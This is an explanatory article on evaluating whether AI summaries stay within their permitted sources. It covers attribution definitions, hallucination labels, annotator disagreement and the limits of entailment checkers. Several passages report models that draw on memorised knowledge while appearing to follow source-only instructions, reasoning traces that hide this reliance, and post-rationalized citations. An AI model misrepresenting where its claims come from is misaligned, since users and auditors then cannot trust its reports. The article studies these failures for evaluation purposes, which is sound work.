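# Measuring whether a model stayed within its permitted sources when summarizing

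## What does it mean for a summary to stay within its sources?

Source-restricted summarization means condensing a set of documents, called the permitted sources, without drawing on anything else. People ask language models to do this when they want to know what particular documents contain, rather than what is known in general. For example, a lawyer may want a digest of one case file, or a hospital may want a patient's notes condensed before a consultation. The restriction is usually a line or two in the prompt.

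Establishing whether a model stayed within its sources is hard because it requires checking both whether the documents support each statement in the summary and whether the model took the statement from them. The model could have written many of the same statements from what it learned in training, without reading the documents.

### How a model writes from documents

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, express this as drawing each new token *rᵢ* from a probability distribution

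*p*( *rᵢ* | *C*, *Q*, *r₁ … rᵢ₋₁* )

where *C* is the context (here, the documents), *Q* is the user's request and the rest is whatever the model has written so far. Everything in the prompt stands to the right of the bar. What the model learned in training sits in *p* itself, in the billions of numerical weights that turn a prompt into probabilities. An instruction to ignore that learning is just more text to the right of the bar. It can make a remembered fact much less likely to appear, but it leaves the weights as they were.

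The documents may come from the user or from a search system. In retrieval-augmented generation, as Fasolino (2026) describes it in *In RAG We Trust?*, software fetches documents when a question arrives and places them in the prompt as evidence, with an instruction to answer from that evidence and not from memory. In both cases the model can draw on the documents or on its training, and *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) calls the choice between them "arbitration".

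Models often use the source they are told to use. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a one-sentence document with a wrong answer to a factual question, for instance that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock* (Gus Trikonis did). When the prompt restricted the models to the document, all five gave its wrong answer essentially every time across 100 questions. When the prompt asked for their own knowledge instead, with the same document still in view, the rate of these wrong answers fell to 6% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to 71% for DeepSeek V3. The instruction largely determined whether the models used the document or their remembered answers, which had been available throughout. Fasolino found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small compressed model, followed instructions similarly. It declined to answer in all 147 runs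 in which it had to rely on three true but off-topic passages, and it got 83.7% right when asked to answer from its own knowledge with no passages. That test used only 37 distinct questions.

Both experiments use questions that ask directly for the fact at issue, which makes the task easier for the models. Instructions to forget a fact work much less well when the fact only influences the answer. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes tests in which three models had to answer as though their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. The instruction worked in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked directly about something later, but in only about 19.2% when a later event influenced the answer. For example, a model answering as if it were 2018 should say that the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020. If it says 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic. Two reasoning models,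 which work through intermediate steps before answering, did better on these indirect questions, succeeding in 48% to 72% of cases.

However, reasoning that doesn't mention forbidden information is only weak evidence that a model didn't use it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before 2023. Some of the events had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the outcomes; others resolved afterwards. If the instruction had fully worked, the forecasts would have been equally good on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Fewer than 2% of the reasoning traces referred to anything after the cutoff, even though the forecasts benefited from later knowledge. The later questions could have been harder, but Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same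 questions from late 2024, and the model whose training covered the outcomes had the lower squared error (0.136 against 0.204).

The 48% should not be applied to summarizing, which is a different task from forecasting. In both tasks, though, the knowledge remains in the weights, and neither a compliant answer nor a refusal shows otherwise. A model that declines to answer may still hold recoverable knowledge in its internal activity, according to *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026). Reliance on memory also seems to vary with the task. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that models tended to prefer the documents when checking claims, where document and memory often clashed, and relied more on memory in common-sense questions, where they clashed less. If that holds generally, models use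 memory most when it agrees with the documents, and nobody would notice them doing so.

### Four claims about a bridge

Suppose a model receives the following note, invented for the purpose, and must summarize it using nothing else.

> Crews have replaced corroded steel under the roadway of the Golden Gate Bridge, which opened in 1937. The repairs cost $6.4 million. Inspections before the work cost another $900,000.

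The model writes:

> Repairs to the Golden Gate Bridge cost $6.4 million. The bridge opened in 1937 and is 1.7 miles long. Crews finished the work two weeks early.

This summary contains four claims, which are statements that a reader can check individually. A claim is supported if a reader of the permitted sources could conclude that it follows from them. People disagree about borderline cases, but none of these four is borderline. A claim's origin is where the model got it, either the permitted sources or the model's own memory. Memory here means what the model learned in training and can produce without a document. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's weights, or parameters. We also classify the claims by truth, assuming that the note's figures are accurate and that the crews did finish on the planned day.

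| Claim | Does the note support it? | Origin | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repairs cost $6.4 million | Yes | The note | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1937 | Yes | The note, memory or both | Yes |
| The bridge is 1.7 miles long | No | Memory | Yes |
| Crews finished two weeks early | No | Memory, in a loose sense | No |

The repair cost is the easiest detail to trace. The figure is invented, so it appears in no training text and the model can only have taken it from the note. *The Geometry of Ignorance* also uses made-up entities, because there is no other way to be sure that a fact was not in a model's training data.

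The length is an unsupported addition, although it is correct. The Golden Gate Bridge, Highway and Transportation District's *facts and figures about the bridge* gives 8,981 feet, or 1.7 miles, including the approaches. The early finish is also an unsupported addition, but it has no factual basis. It came from memory only in the sense that the model had learned in training how reports about repairs tend to go and generated a plausible ending.

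The opening year is the difficult one because a model would write the same sentence whether it copied the year from the note or recalled it from training. The bridge opened on May 27, 1937, according to EBSCO's *Golden Gate Bridge Opens*, and the date of such a famous event must appear many times in any large training set. The model may also combine the two, mentioning an opening year because the note does but recalling the year itself from training.

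The table omits claims that come from the sources but aren't supported by them. If the model had confused the two sums and written that the repairs cost $900,000, the claim would have come from the note, but the note wouldn't have supported it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of misreading to distinguish support from origin. A search for supporting passages finds nothing, while a search for the passage that caused the error finds the inspection figure. A claim can therefore be supported by the sources and come from them, have only one of these properties, or have neither.

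### Corroborating a claim and contributing to it

Research on attribution has the same split, as two groups of researchers had used the word for different things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names and defines both meanings. A corroborative attribution links a claim to a source that supports it. The test is a yes-or-no function of the claim and the source. Stricter versions require the source to contain the claim's exact words or a paraphrase of them, while looser ones require only that the source entail the claim. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the claim, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model or a person had written it.

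A contributive attribution links a claim to a source that helped produce it. The attribution function takes the model as a parameter and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how much the source mattered, judged against a counterfactual. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training data, where the counterfactual is what the model would have written if its training set had lacked the document. In an appendix, they extend the definition to documents in the prompt, which is the version relevant to summaries. The counterfactual is then what the model would have written if the prompt had lacked the document.

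One way to score the effect of removing a source is to measure how far the probability of the original wording shifts. Another is to check whether the meaning of the output changes. Suppose a model answers "3,475 kilometers" when asked for the diameter of the moon. If removing a source changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the meaning. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", it did not, even though the probability of the original words may have shifted a lot.

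Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, combine the two relations in a definition for citations. Let a model write a statement and cite a document for it. The citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. The document was in the model's context.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

The second condition alone is citation correctness, and most evaluations test only that. Wallat and colleagues argue that it is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document stating this. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have recalled the answer first and then looked for a document that agreed, which makes the citation post-rationalized. They also report finding post-rationalized citations in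 an experiment with a commercial model. The output is identical in both cases, so reading it cannot show where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, therefore treat origin, which can be contextual or parametric, as a hidden variable that an investigator has to infer from some intervention.

The definition also fits a summary without citations if we treat the whole note as the implied citation for every sentence. The repair cost then meets all three conditions. The length fails the second, and so does the $900,000 figure, although it clearly came from misreading the note. The opening year meets the first two conditions but may or may not meet the third.

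The meaning of "causally affected" is not obvious for the opening year. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains. The two are the same when the model can get the knowledge only from the passage. If the knowledge is also in the model's weights, deleting the passage may leave the output unchanged, and the passage then scores near zero even though it supports the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the passage was either irrelevant or redundant. There may be no single correct answer about which source 1937 came from, since either alone would have been enough.

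The instruction to use "nothing but the documents" also can't be taken literally, because the model needs its training to read English and to know that a bridge has a roadway. Whether a summary stays within its sources depends on where the factual content of its claims comes from. Using training to understand and summarize the documents does not count against the model.

### Contradiction, addition and truth

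The usual terms for different kinds of unsupported claims predate the current generation of models. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. The researchers called material without support in the article a hallucination, and distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the article, as when a system described Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, as a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that the article lacks. The misread repair cost would be intrinsic, while the length and the early finish would be extrinsic.

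This distinction is close to the one between contradicting a source and adding to it, but the two do not match exactly. The $900,000 claim contradicts the note because they cannot both be right. The claim about an early finish adds to the note, which does not say when the work ended. That claim would have contradicted the note if the note had recorded that crews finished on schedule. The two distinctions differ because the intrinsic kind also includes distortions that the source merely fails to confirm, which is how Maynez and colleagues describe the line about Khan.

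More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. Those systems are long obsolete, so the finding about human writers is now more relevant. Unsupported material appeared in 76.9% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written for the same articles. Nearly all of it was extrinsic and presumably true, because a journalist who knows that an election took place in 2016 will mention the year whether or not the article does. Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable when they are factual and improve the summary.

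That view is reasonable for general-purpose summaries, but not when the model was told to use nothing else, because including the 1.7 miles then breaks the instruction even if the figure is accurate. Conversely, if the note had misprinted the opening year as 1936, a summary that repeated the error would have been faithful to its source, while one that gave the correct year, 1937, would have broken the instruction. Changing a fact in the source is also the simplest way to detect when a model is relying on memory, and edited-source tests use this method. In this literature, "faithful" often means only that the source supports the text, while Wallat and colleagues' definition of citation faithfulness also requires that the source caused the model to write it.

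### Who needs which property

A reader deciding whether a summary's statements are safe to repeat needs to know whether the sources support them, and needs some trust in those sources. Knowing where the model got a statement adds little. If the summary says 1937, the reader can check whether the note gives the same number, however the model produced it. Worledge and colleagues list fact checking among the uses that need only corroborative attribution. They treat corroboration as critical for summaries of clinical notes, and add that contributive attribution could show whether irrelevant training material had influenced the text.

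The origin of a claim matters to someone asking what a fixed body of evidence shows. In the forecasting that Li and colleagues studied, for example, a forecast made "as of 2023" is worthless as a test if the model had already seen the result. Similarly, an investigator may want to know what a set of witness statements would suggest to a reader without hindsight. The statements may support every claim in the model's summary, but the model may still have picked those claims, or settled an ambiguous passage, because it remembered how the case ended. Abbas and colleagues also argue that a cited passage does not help confirm a claim that did not come from it, even if the two agree.

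An auditor who wants to know whether a model follows instructions also needs to check origin. This is partly because a model that recalls 1937 instead of reading it will pass a support check on this note and fail on the next one, where the document is newer than the training data or differs from what the model remembers. Worledge and colleagues note that auditing for memorized text requires both support and origin, because the output must match a training document exactly and that document must have influenced it.

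### Two measures of accuracy

Automatic methods for judging support or origin make mistakes, which researchers mostly report with two figures. One is balanced accuracy, which suits methods that give a verdict. An entailment checker, for example, is a model that judges whether a source supports a claim. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

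When most claims have support, plain accuracy can rank a useless checker above a useful one. Suppose 90 of 100 claims have support and 10 do not. A checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. A checker that accepts 81 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 7 of the 10 unsupported ones is right 88% of the time, and its balanced accuracy is (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%.

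AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits methods that give a score and leave the cutoff to the user. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Suppose a detector is meant to score claims from the model's memory above claims from the source. It gives two claims from memory scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three claims from the source scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.8 is higher than all three source scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two. The memory claim therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

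Neither figure reflects how rare the positive cases are. Suppose that 50 claims in 1,000 came from memory, and that a detector flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, but only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

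## Who decides whether a source supports a claim?

The claims about the bridge were easy to label, but many real claims are not, and someone has to decide whether the source supports them. Researchers evaluate every automatic method in this field by comparing its verdicts with human labels. If two careful people would label a claim differently, a checker whose verdict is marked wrong may only have followed a different rule from the labeler's.

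### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave the definition of support that many later benchmarks build on. They call a statement *s* Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source passage. The test does not depend on whether *s* is true.

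The statement must also make sense on its own. Annotators can't check "He was 25 years old" until they know who "he" is and what time the statement refers to, so they have to judge its full meaning in context, which here is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. They first read the summary without the source and say whether they understand it, so that they can't use the source to fill gaps in the summary. Then they see the source and say whether it supports everything in the summary.

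The whole summary fails if even one phrase is misleading, one piece of context is missing or one detail is slightly altered. Rashkin and colleagues judged whole summaries because accurate sentences can mislead in combination, for instance when they put events in the wrong order.

Nine trained, full-time annotators applied the test, with five judging each item. On news summaries, 89% of pairs of judgments matched. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.69. Two of the researchers also labeled 50 summaries and 50 answers to questions, and they tended to be stricter when they disagreed with the annotators. In one case, the answer named "john mayer" as the creator of a charity fund, but the source sentence reporting this used only "mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers rejected it because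 the difference in names could leave some doubt that this was the same person.

Journalists often fail the test. Annotators passed only 54% of the human-written reference summaries they could understand, compared with 99% for a system that copied sentences from the article. One reference summary mentioned that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article didn't say. The writer probably assumed sports readers knew.

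### Splitting a summary into claims

A single verdict on a long summary doesn't show how much of it is wrong, so most later methods split the text and judge the pieces. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split it into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The score of a text *y* is

*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in *y*)

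and a model's score is the average over the texts it wrote, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer. Sentences by ChatGPT contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

The formula assumes that every fact matters equally, that the source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a given fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because they nearly meet these assumptions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model. Summaries of contracts or medical notes are probably harder to label.

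The score also depends on how a sentence is split. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three ways of splitting the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." Suppose the source gives this figure for 2025 and everything else matches.

| Method | Pieces | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | The whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0% |
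| RefChecker | The population is 64.5 million; the figure is for 2026; the figure excludes overseas departments | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| TriQua | A core fact (the population) with two qualifiers (the year and the exclusion) | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The same sentence with the same mistake scores either zero or two thirds. RefChecker and TriQua agree here, but they can give different results. RefChecker's first piece is the unrestricted claim that France has 64.5 million people, and a checker could reject that too if the source also gives a larger total that includes the overseas departments. TriQua keeps the core fact and its qualifiers together during checking and then marks the part that is wrong.

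The differences between methods shrink over many sentences. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores with its main model differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. The human scores were calculated as shares of atomic facts, which probably favors methods that split text into small pieces.

Splitting a claim too finely can hide an error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both pieces would pass even if the source gave a different birth year. Several methods therefore keep or restore context. SAFE replaces pronouns and vague references with names, Molecular Facts adds just enough detail to identify the person or thing in question, and VeriScore keeps times and places attached to the claim.

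Splitting a claim into parts can also make verdicts less accurate, because the parts lose context. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence for each part. On FEVER, a set of short claims for fact-checking, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model then compared the evidence it had found with the full claim, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting had lowered accuracy, this extra step recovered about half of the loss.

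### Strict and lenient rules

Even with a sensible split, annotators need to know how much they may infer. Suppose the note about the Golden Gate Bridge also said that the new steel "may last 50 years", and a second permitted document reported that an Oakland firm had replaced steel under the bridge's roadway. Annotators may accept only what a document states in the same or equivalent words if the rule is strict ("do not infer"), but also what follows by ordinary reasoning and widely shared knowledge if it is lenient.

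| Claim | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| The new steel will last 50 years | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Repairs and inspections together cost $7.3 million | Unsupported | Supported |
| The repairs took place in California | Unsupported | Supported |
| An Oakland firm carried out the $6.4 million repairs | Unsupported | Supported, if both documents describe the same job |

A summary consisting of these four claims would score 0% under the strict rule and 75% under the lenient one.

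A summary that changes "may" to "will" fails under both rules because its claim is stronger than the source's. Changing "will" to "may" is less clear-cut. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) instruct the models they test as graders to allow wording that is weaker or less certain than the document's and to reject wording that is stronger. Rashkin and colleagues ask annotators to fail a summary for any slightly altered detail, so an annotator following their rule might reject both changes.

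**Arithmetic.** The $7.3 million is the sum of two figures in the note, so reaching it requires no outside fact. Rashkin and colleagues' definition allows this kind of step, such as working out Harrison's age from his date of birth and the album's release date. But they also tell annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text, and they list sums among the cases that people may find hard to judge. One of their examples adds the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To accept that total, the annotator must also know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rounding can also be hard to judge, as when a document gives 1000.3 and the claim says 1000.

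Whether a source seems to support a claim can depend on what the reader already knows. One of the articles that Ding and colleagues use says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so golf fans will see a paraphrase, while other readers will see an unsupported claim. Ding and colleagues label such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that they follow from the document combined with outside knowledge, but not from the document alone. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for the missing knowledge. About 9% of 2,044 summary sentences got this label, compared with 15% that were fabricated or contradicted the document.

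The label is useful, but it covers both using outside knowledge to interpret a source and using it to add facts. A reader needs outside knowledge to understand what the article says about Nicklaus, but the sentence about him is arguably just a reading of the source. The bridge's length of 1.7 miles also fits the definition, even though length isn't in the note, and adding it breaks a source-only instruction.

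Rashkin and colleagues allow support to come from several passages and several steps of reasoning. When a claim draws on two documents, the risk is what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork aggregation, where each part of the claim has support somewhere but the documents don't describe one coherent event. Splitting the claim makes this error harder to catch. If the Oakland firm had replaced the steel in an earlier repair, the last claim in the table would be false, yet a checker could still find one passage that supports the firm and another that supports the cost.

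### How often annotators disagree

Disagreements like these are common enough to change which checker looks best. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gathered examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, a standard collection for testing entailment checkers. They first used a model to filter out claims that were unverifiable as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," which removed about 42% of the examples. After further filtering and balancing, 1,749 remained.

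Four language models then judged the remaining claims. The researchers reviewed the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and in which three other model judges found its reasoning sound. They decided that the original label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68 and the answer was debatable in 159. Wrong and debatable labels made up about 16% of the collection, and the unreviewed examples may contain more. The reviewers initially agreed with each other in only 52.4% of cases.

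The debatable cases most often involved documents with incomplete or indirect information (38%), followed by ambiguous wording (30%), a need for outside knowledge (20%) and numerical precision (10%). After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable cases, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers. The larger models that overtook it had ranked lower partly because of the bad labels.

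Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, made such borderline cases part of the benchmark. They took 75 passages and summaries of each by ten models, 750 summaries in all. They selected passages on which five automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries, so error rates on FaithBench say little about ordinary documents. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every suspicious stretch of text, with at least two people reading each summary. They chose from four labels:

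- **Questionable:** whether this is a hallucination depends on whom one asks.
- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Intrinsic:** the passage contradicts it.
- **Extrinsic:** the passage neither supports nor implies it, and it isn't factual.

Bao and colleagues group intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations as "unwanted", and call a summary without any marks "consistent". They use "extrinsic" more narrowly than Maynez and colleagues, who used it for any addition, true or false. The bridge's length would be extrinsic under Maynez's scheme but benign under Bao's, while the invented early finish would be extrinsic under both.

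To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that an annotator had used anywhere in it. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 when the three categories were unwanted, questionable, and everything milder. Annotators had discussed their disagreements before these figures were calculated, though they could keep their original label if they felt confident. In the first round, when they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. An alpha of 0.749 therefore doesn't mean that two people working independently from the same guidelines would agree this well.

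The best automatic detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 62% on the same summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 84% for a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini.

Ding and colleagues relabeled many of the FaithBench documents and summaries, and sometimes overruled a unanimous verdict. One passage says that this is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the FaithBench annotators found this consistent. Ding and colleagues marked it Out-Dependent, because one has to know when the 46th prize took place. The FaithBench annotators, who were specialists, had used outside knowledge without recording it, so any detector that objected to "2014" would have been marked wrong under the original labels.

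### What "benign" concedes

The benign label lets annotators excuse an addition because it is true and helpful, much as Maynez and colleagues did. That is the wrong standard when the user has ruled out other sources. The scoring makes the problem worse, because Bao and colleagues group benign summaries with consistent ones when they grade detectors. A detector that flagged a summary for adding the bridge's length would be marked wrong, even though a user who had ruled out other sources would want to know about that addition.

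Whether questionable and benign hallucinations count also affects how models compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its FaithBench summaries, which tied it for third best among the ten models. When questionable and benign ones are also counted, its rate rises to 83% and it drops to seventh. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rises from 44% to 61%, but it moves up from second to first.

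Ding and colleagues object that the definition of "benign" is too subjective to apply consistently because it depends on what a reader would welcome. The right label is also unclear when the source is wrong. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell, and say that "water is odorless" is then a hallucination, despite being true. The passage contradicts the statement, so it is an intrinsic hallucination, but world knowledge supports it, which is part of the definition of benign. Annotators could defend either label, even though the statement plainly departs from the source.

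### When human writers add background

A recent experiment shows how much the rule on outside knowledge can matter. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Four automatic methods, including FActScore and VeriScore, split the summaries into claims and checked them against the source and the web. The researchers then turned off web search and repeated the check against the source alone. The scores below are averages over the four methods, where 1 means full support.

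| Dataset | Human | Five models | Human minus model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (Chinese novels) | 0.843 | 0.771–0.789 | +0.063 |
| SciNews (science papers, for lay readers) | 0.689 | 0.724–0.752 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm (sets of news articles) | 0.816 | 0.737–0.763 | +0.065 |
| VISTA (conference talks) | 0.798 | 0.721–0.748 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum (EU law) | 0.850 | 0.779–0.803 | +0.063 |

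Human summaries scored higher on four datasets, but on SciNews every model scored higher than the humans. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to background knowledge. People who explain a science paper to the public routinely add accurate context that the paper leaves out, and this context counts as unsupported in a source-only check. The models kept closer to the paper. When web evidence was available again, the human score on SciNews recovered to about the level of the other datasets, as expected if most of the unsupported statements were true. The evidence is indirect, and GPT-5.4 did the checking in all four methods, but the explanation fits the task well.

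The SciNews result doesn't show that the models are better at following a source-only instruction, because they weren't given one on that dataset. Their prompt asked for plain language, with brief definitions of technical terms and an analogy where useful. It also told them to preserve hedges and not to strengthen the paper's claims. A correct definition could therefore follow the prompt but lose marks in the source-only check. The prompts for the other four datasets did forbid outside information, so the models' scores there are a better, though imperfect, guide to whether they complied. The human SciNews summaries came from an existing dataset, and the people who wrote them never saw the prompt, so their score of 0.689 isn't evidence that they broke a source-only rule.

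## How well do entailment checkers find unsupported claims?

Labeling every claim by hand is too slow for routine use, so most evaluations use an entailment checker. The best checkers now average about 79.5% balanced accuracy on the main public benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. They do worse when checking summaries of full news articles, which is close to the task here.

### From scores to a verdict

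A checker reads a passage and a claim and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the passage is to support the claim. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, and Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, describe much the same procedure for turning these scores into verdicts:

1. Split the summary into claims, often simply its sentences.
2. Split the source into passages *d₁ … dₖ* if it is too long for the checker to read at once.
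3. Score every claim *c* against every passage, which gives *M*(*dⱼ*, *c*).
4. Keep the highest score for each claim: *s*(*c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*dⱼ*, *c*).
5. Accept the claim if *s*(*c*) is above a threshold, usually 0.5.
6. Combine the verdicts. The average gives the share of claims with support, as in FActScore. A stricter version takes the minimum, so one rejected claim fails the whole summary.

Suppose a checker reads the note about the Golden Gate Bridge one sentence at a time. The first sentence covers the steel and the opening year, the second covers the repair cost, and the third covers the inspection cost. The scores in this example are invented.

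| Claim | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the Golden Gate Bridge cost $6.4 million | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.44 | Rejected |
| The bridge opened in 1937 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Accepted |
| The bridge is 1.7 miles long | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Rejected |
| Crews finished two weeks early | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Rejected |

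The summary scores 25%, although the note supports half of its claims. The checker rejected the claim about the repair cost because one sentence of the note names the bridge and another gives the sum. It would probably have accepted the claim if it had checked it against the whole note at once.

### Where the errors come in

Godbole and Jia tested the effect of splitting the source by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on 500-token pieces. The checker accepted claims 6% less often on average when it read the pieces. The drop was concentrated among claims whose shared wording with the document was spread across several pieces. On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of verdicts on these claims switched from supported to unsupported. Newer checkers can read more at once. In its model card for *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, Bespoke Labs recommends splitting only documents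 longer than 32,000 tokens, but adds that other passage sizes may work better for some uses.

A longer reading window doesn't help a checker verify claims that draw on several permitted sources if it still reads those sources one at a time. Tang and colleagues assume that a single document can support each claim. They note that several documents could be joined, but the datasets they studied didn't require it. Checking a summary of ten witness statements probably would.

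Taking the highest score can also let unsupported claims pass, because a checker only has to make a mistake on one passage. If a checker wrongly accepted 2% of claim-passage pairs, and its errors were independent, an unsupported claim compared with 20 passages would pass about a third of the time. The effect seems smaller in practice. In Godbole and Jia's test, splitting the document turned a rejection into an acceptance less than 5% of the time.

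The scores depend too much on shared wording. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appeared in the document. Among the summaries and long answers with the most overlap, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. "The repairs cost $900,000" is the kind of claim they miss, since every word of it is in the note. Checkers also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased heavily.

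Other claims require the checker to combine statements. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview in which one speaker says that airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control. Another speaker replies, "Weather, I understand," but insists that airlines can control labor problems. A model summarized this as experts disagreeing with the airlines about both. To reject that summary, a checker has to check each disagreement separately and identify that the second speaker accepted the airlines' position on weather. Seo and colleagues found that small checkers are weakest on this sort of problem. MiniCheck came within four points of OpenAI's o1 on the LLM-AggreFact examples but trailed it by 16 points on CoverBench, whose claims need more complex reasoning.

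Arithmetic is harder still for small models. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) turned grade-school math problems into short documents, each with one correct and one incorrect claim about the answer. MiniCheck was right 51.3% of the time and their own checker 52.2%, so both did about as well as guessing. Neither would be much use for checking whether the bridge's repairs and inspections together cost $7.3 million.

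A checker can also draw on its memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models to judge claims and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, for four rounds. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". On FEVER, whose claims come with Wikipedia text, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. GPT-4o mini kept 45% and 22%. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because the text may state a fact more than once, but that explanation gets weaker with each round.

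These are older and smaller models, and training can largely fix the problem. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama on examples with the evidence removed, it kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion. Training only on claims with their evidence made the problem worse. The model kept 89% of its accuracy after the first deletion, although its ordinary accuracy rose to 96%. A high score on a fact-checking test therefore doesn't show that a checker is reading the source. This matters most when a summary adds something true that isn't in the source. If the summarizing model adds from memory that the Golden Gate Bridge is 1.7 miles long, a checker that also remembers the length may accept the claim.

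The right threshold depends on what the user wants to know. Godbole and Jia estimated how often different models made unsupported claims in news summaries. With the default threshold, the estimates were off by 3.9 percentage points on average. The threshold that gave the right total for one model reduced the error for the others to 1.9 points, but the one with the best balanced accuracy raised it to 14.8.

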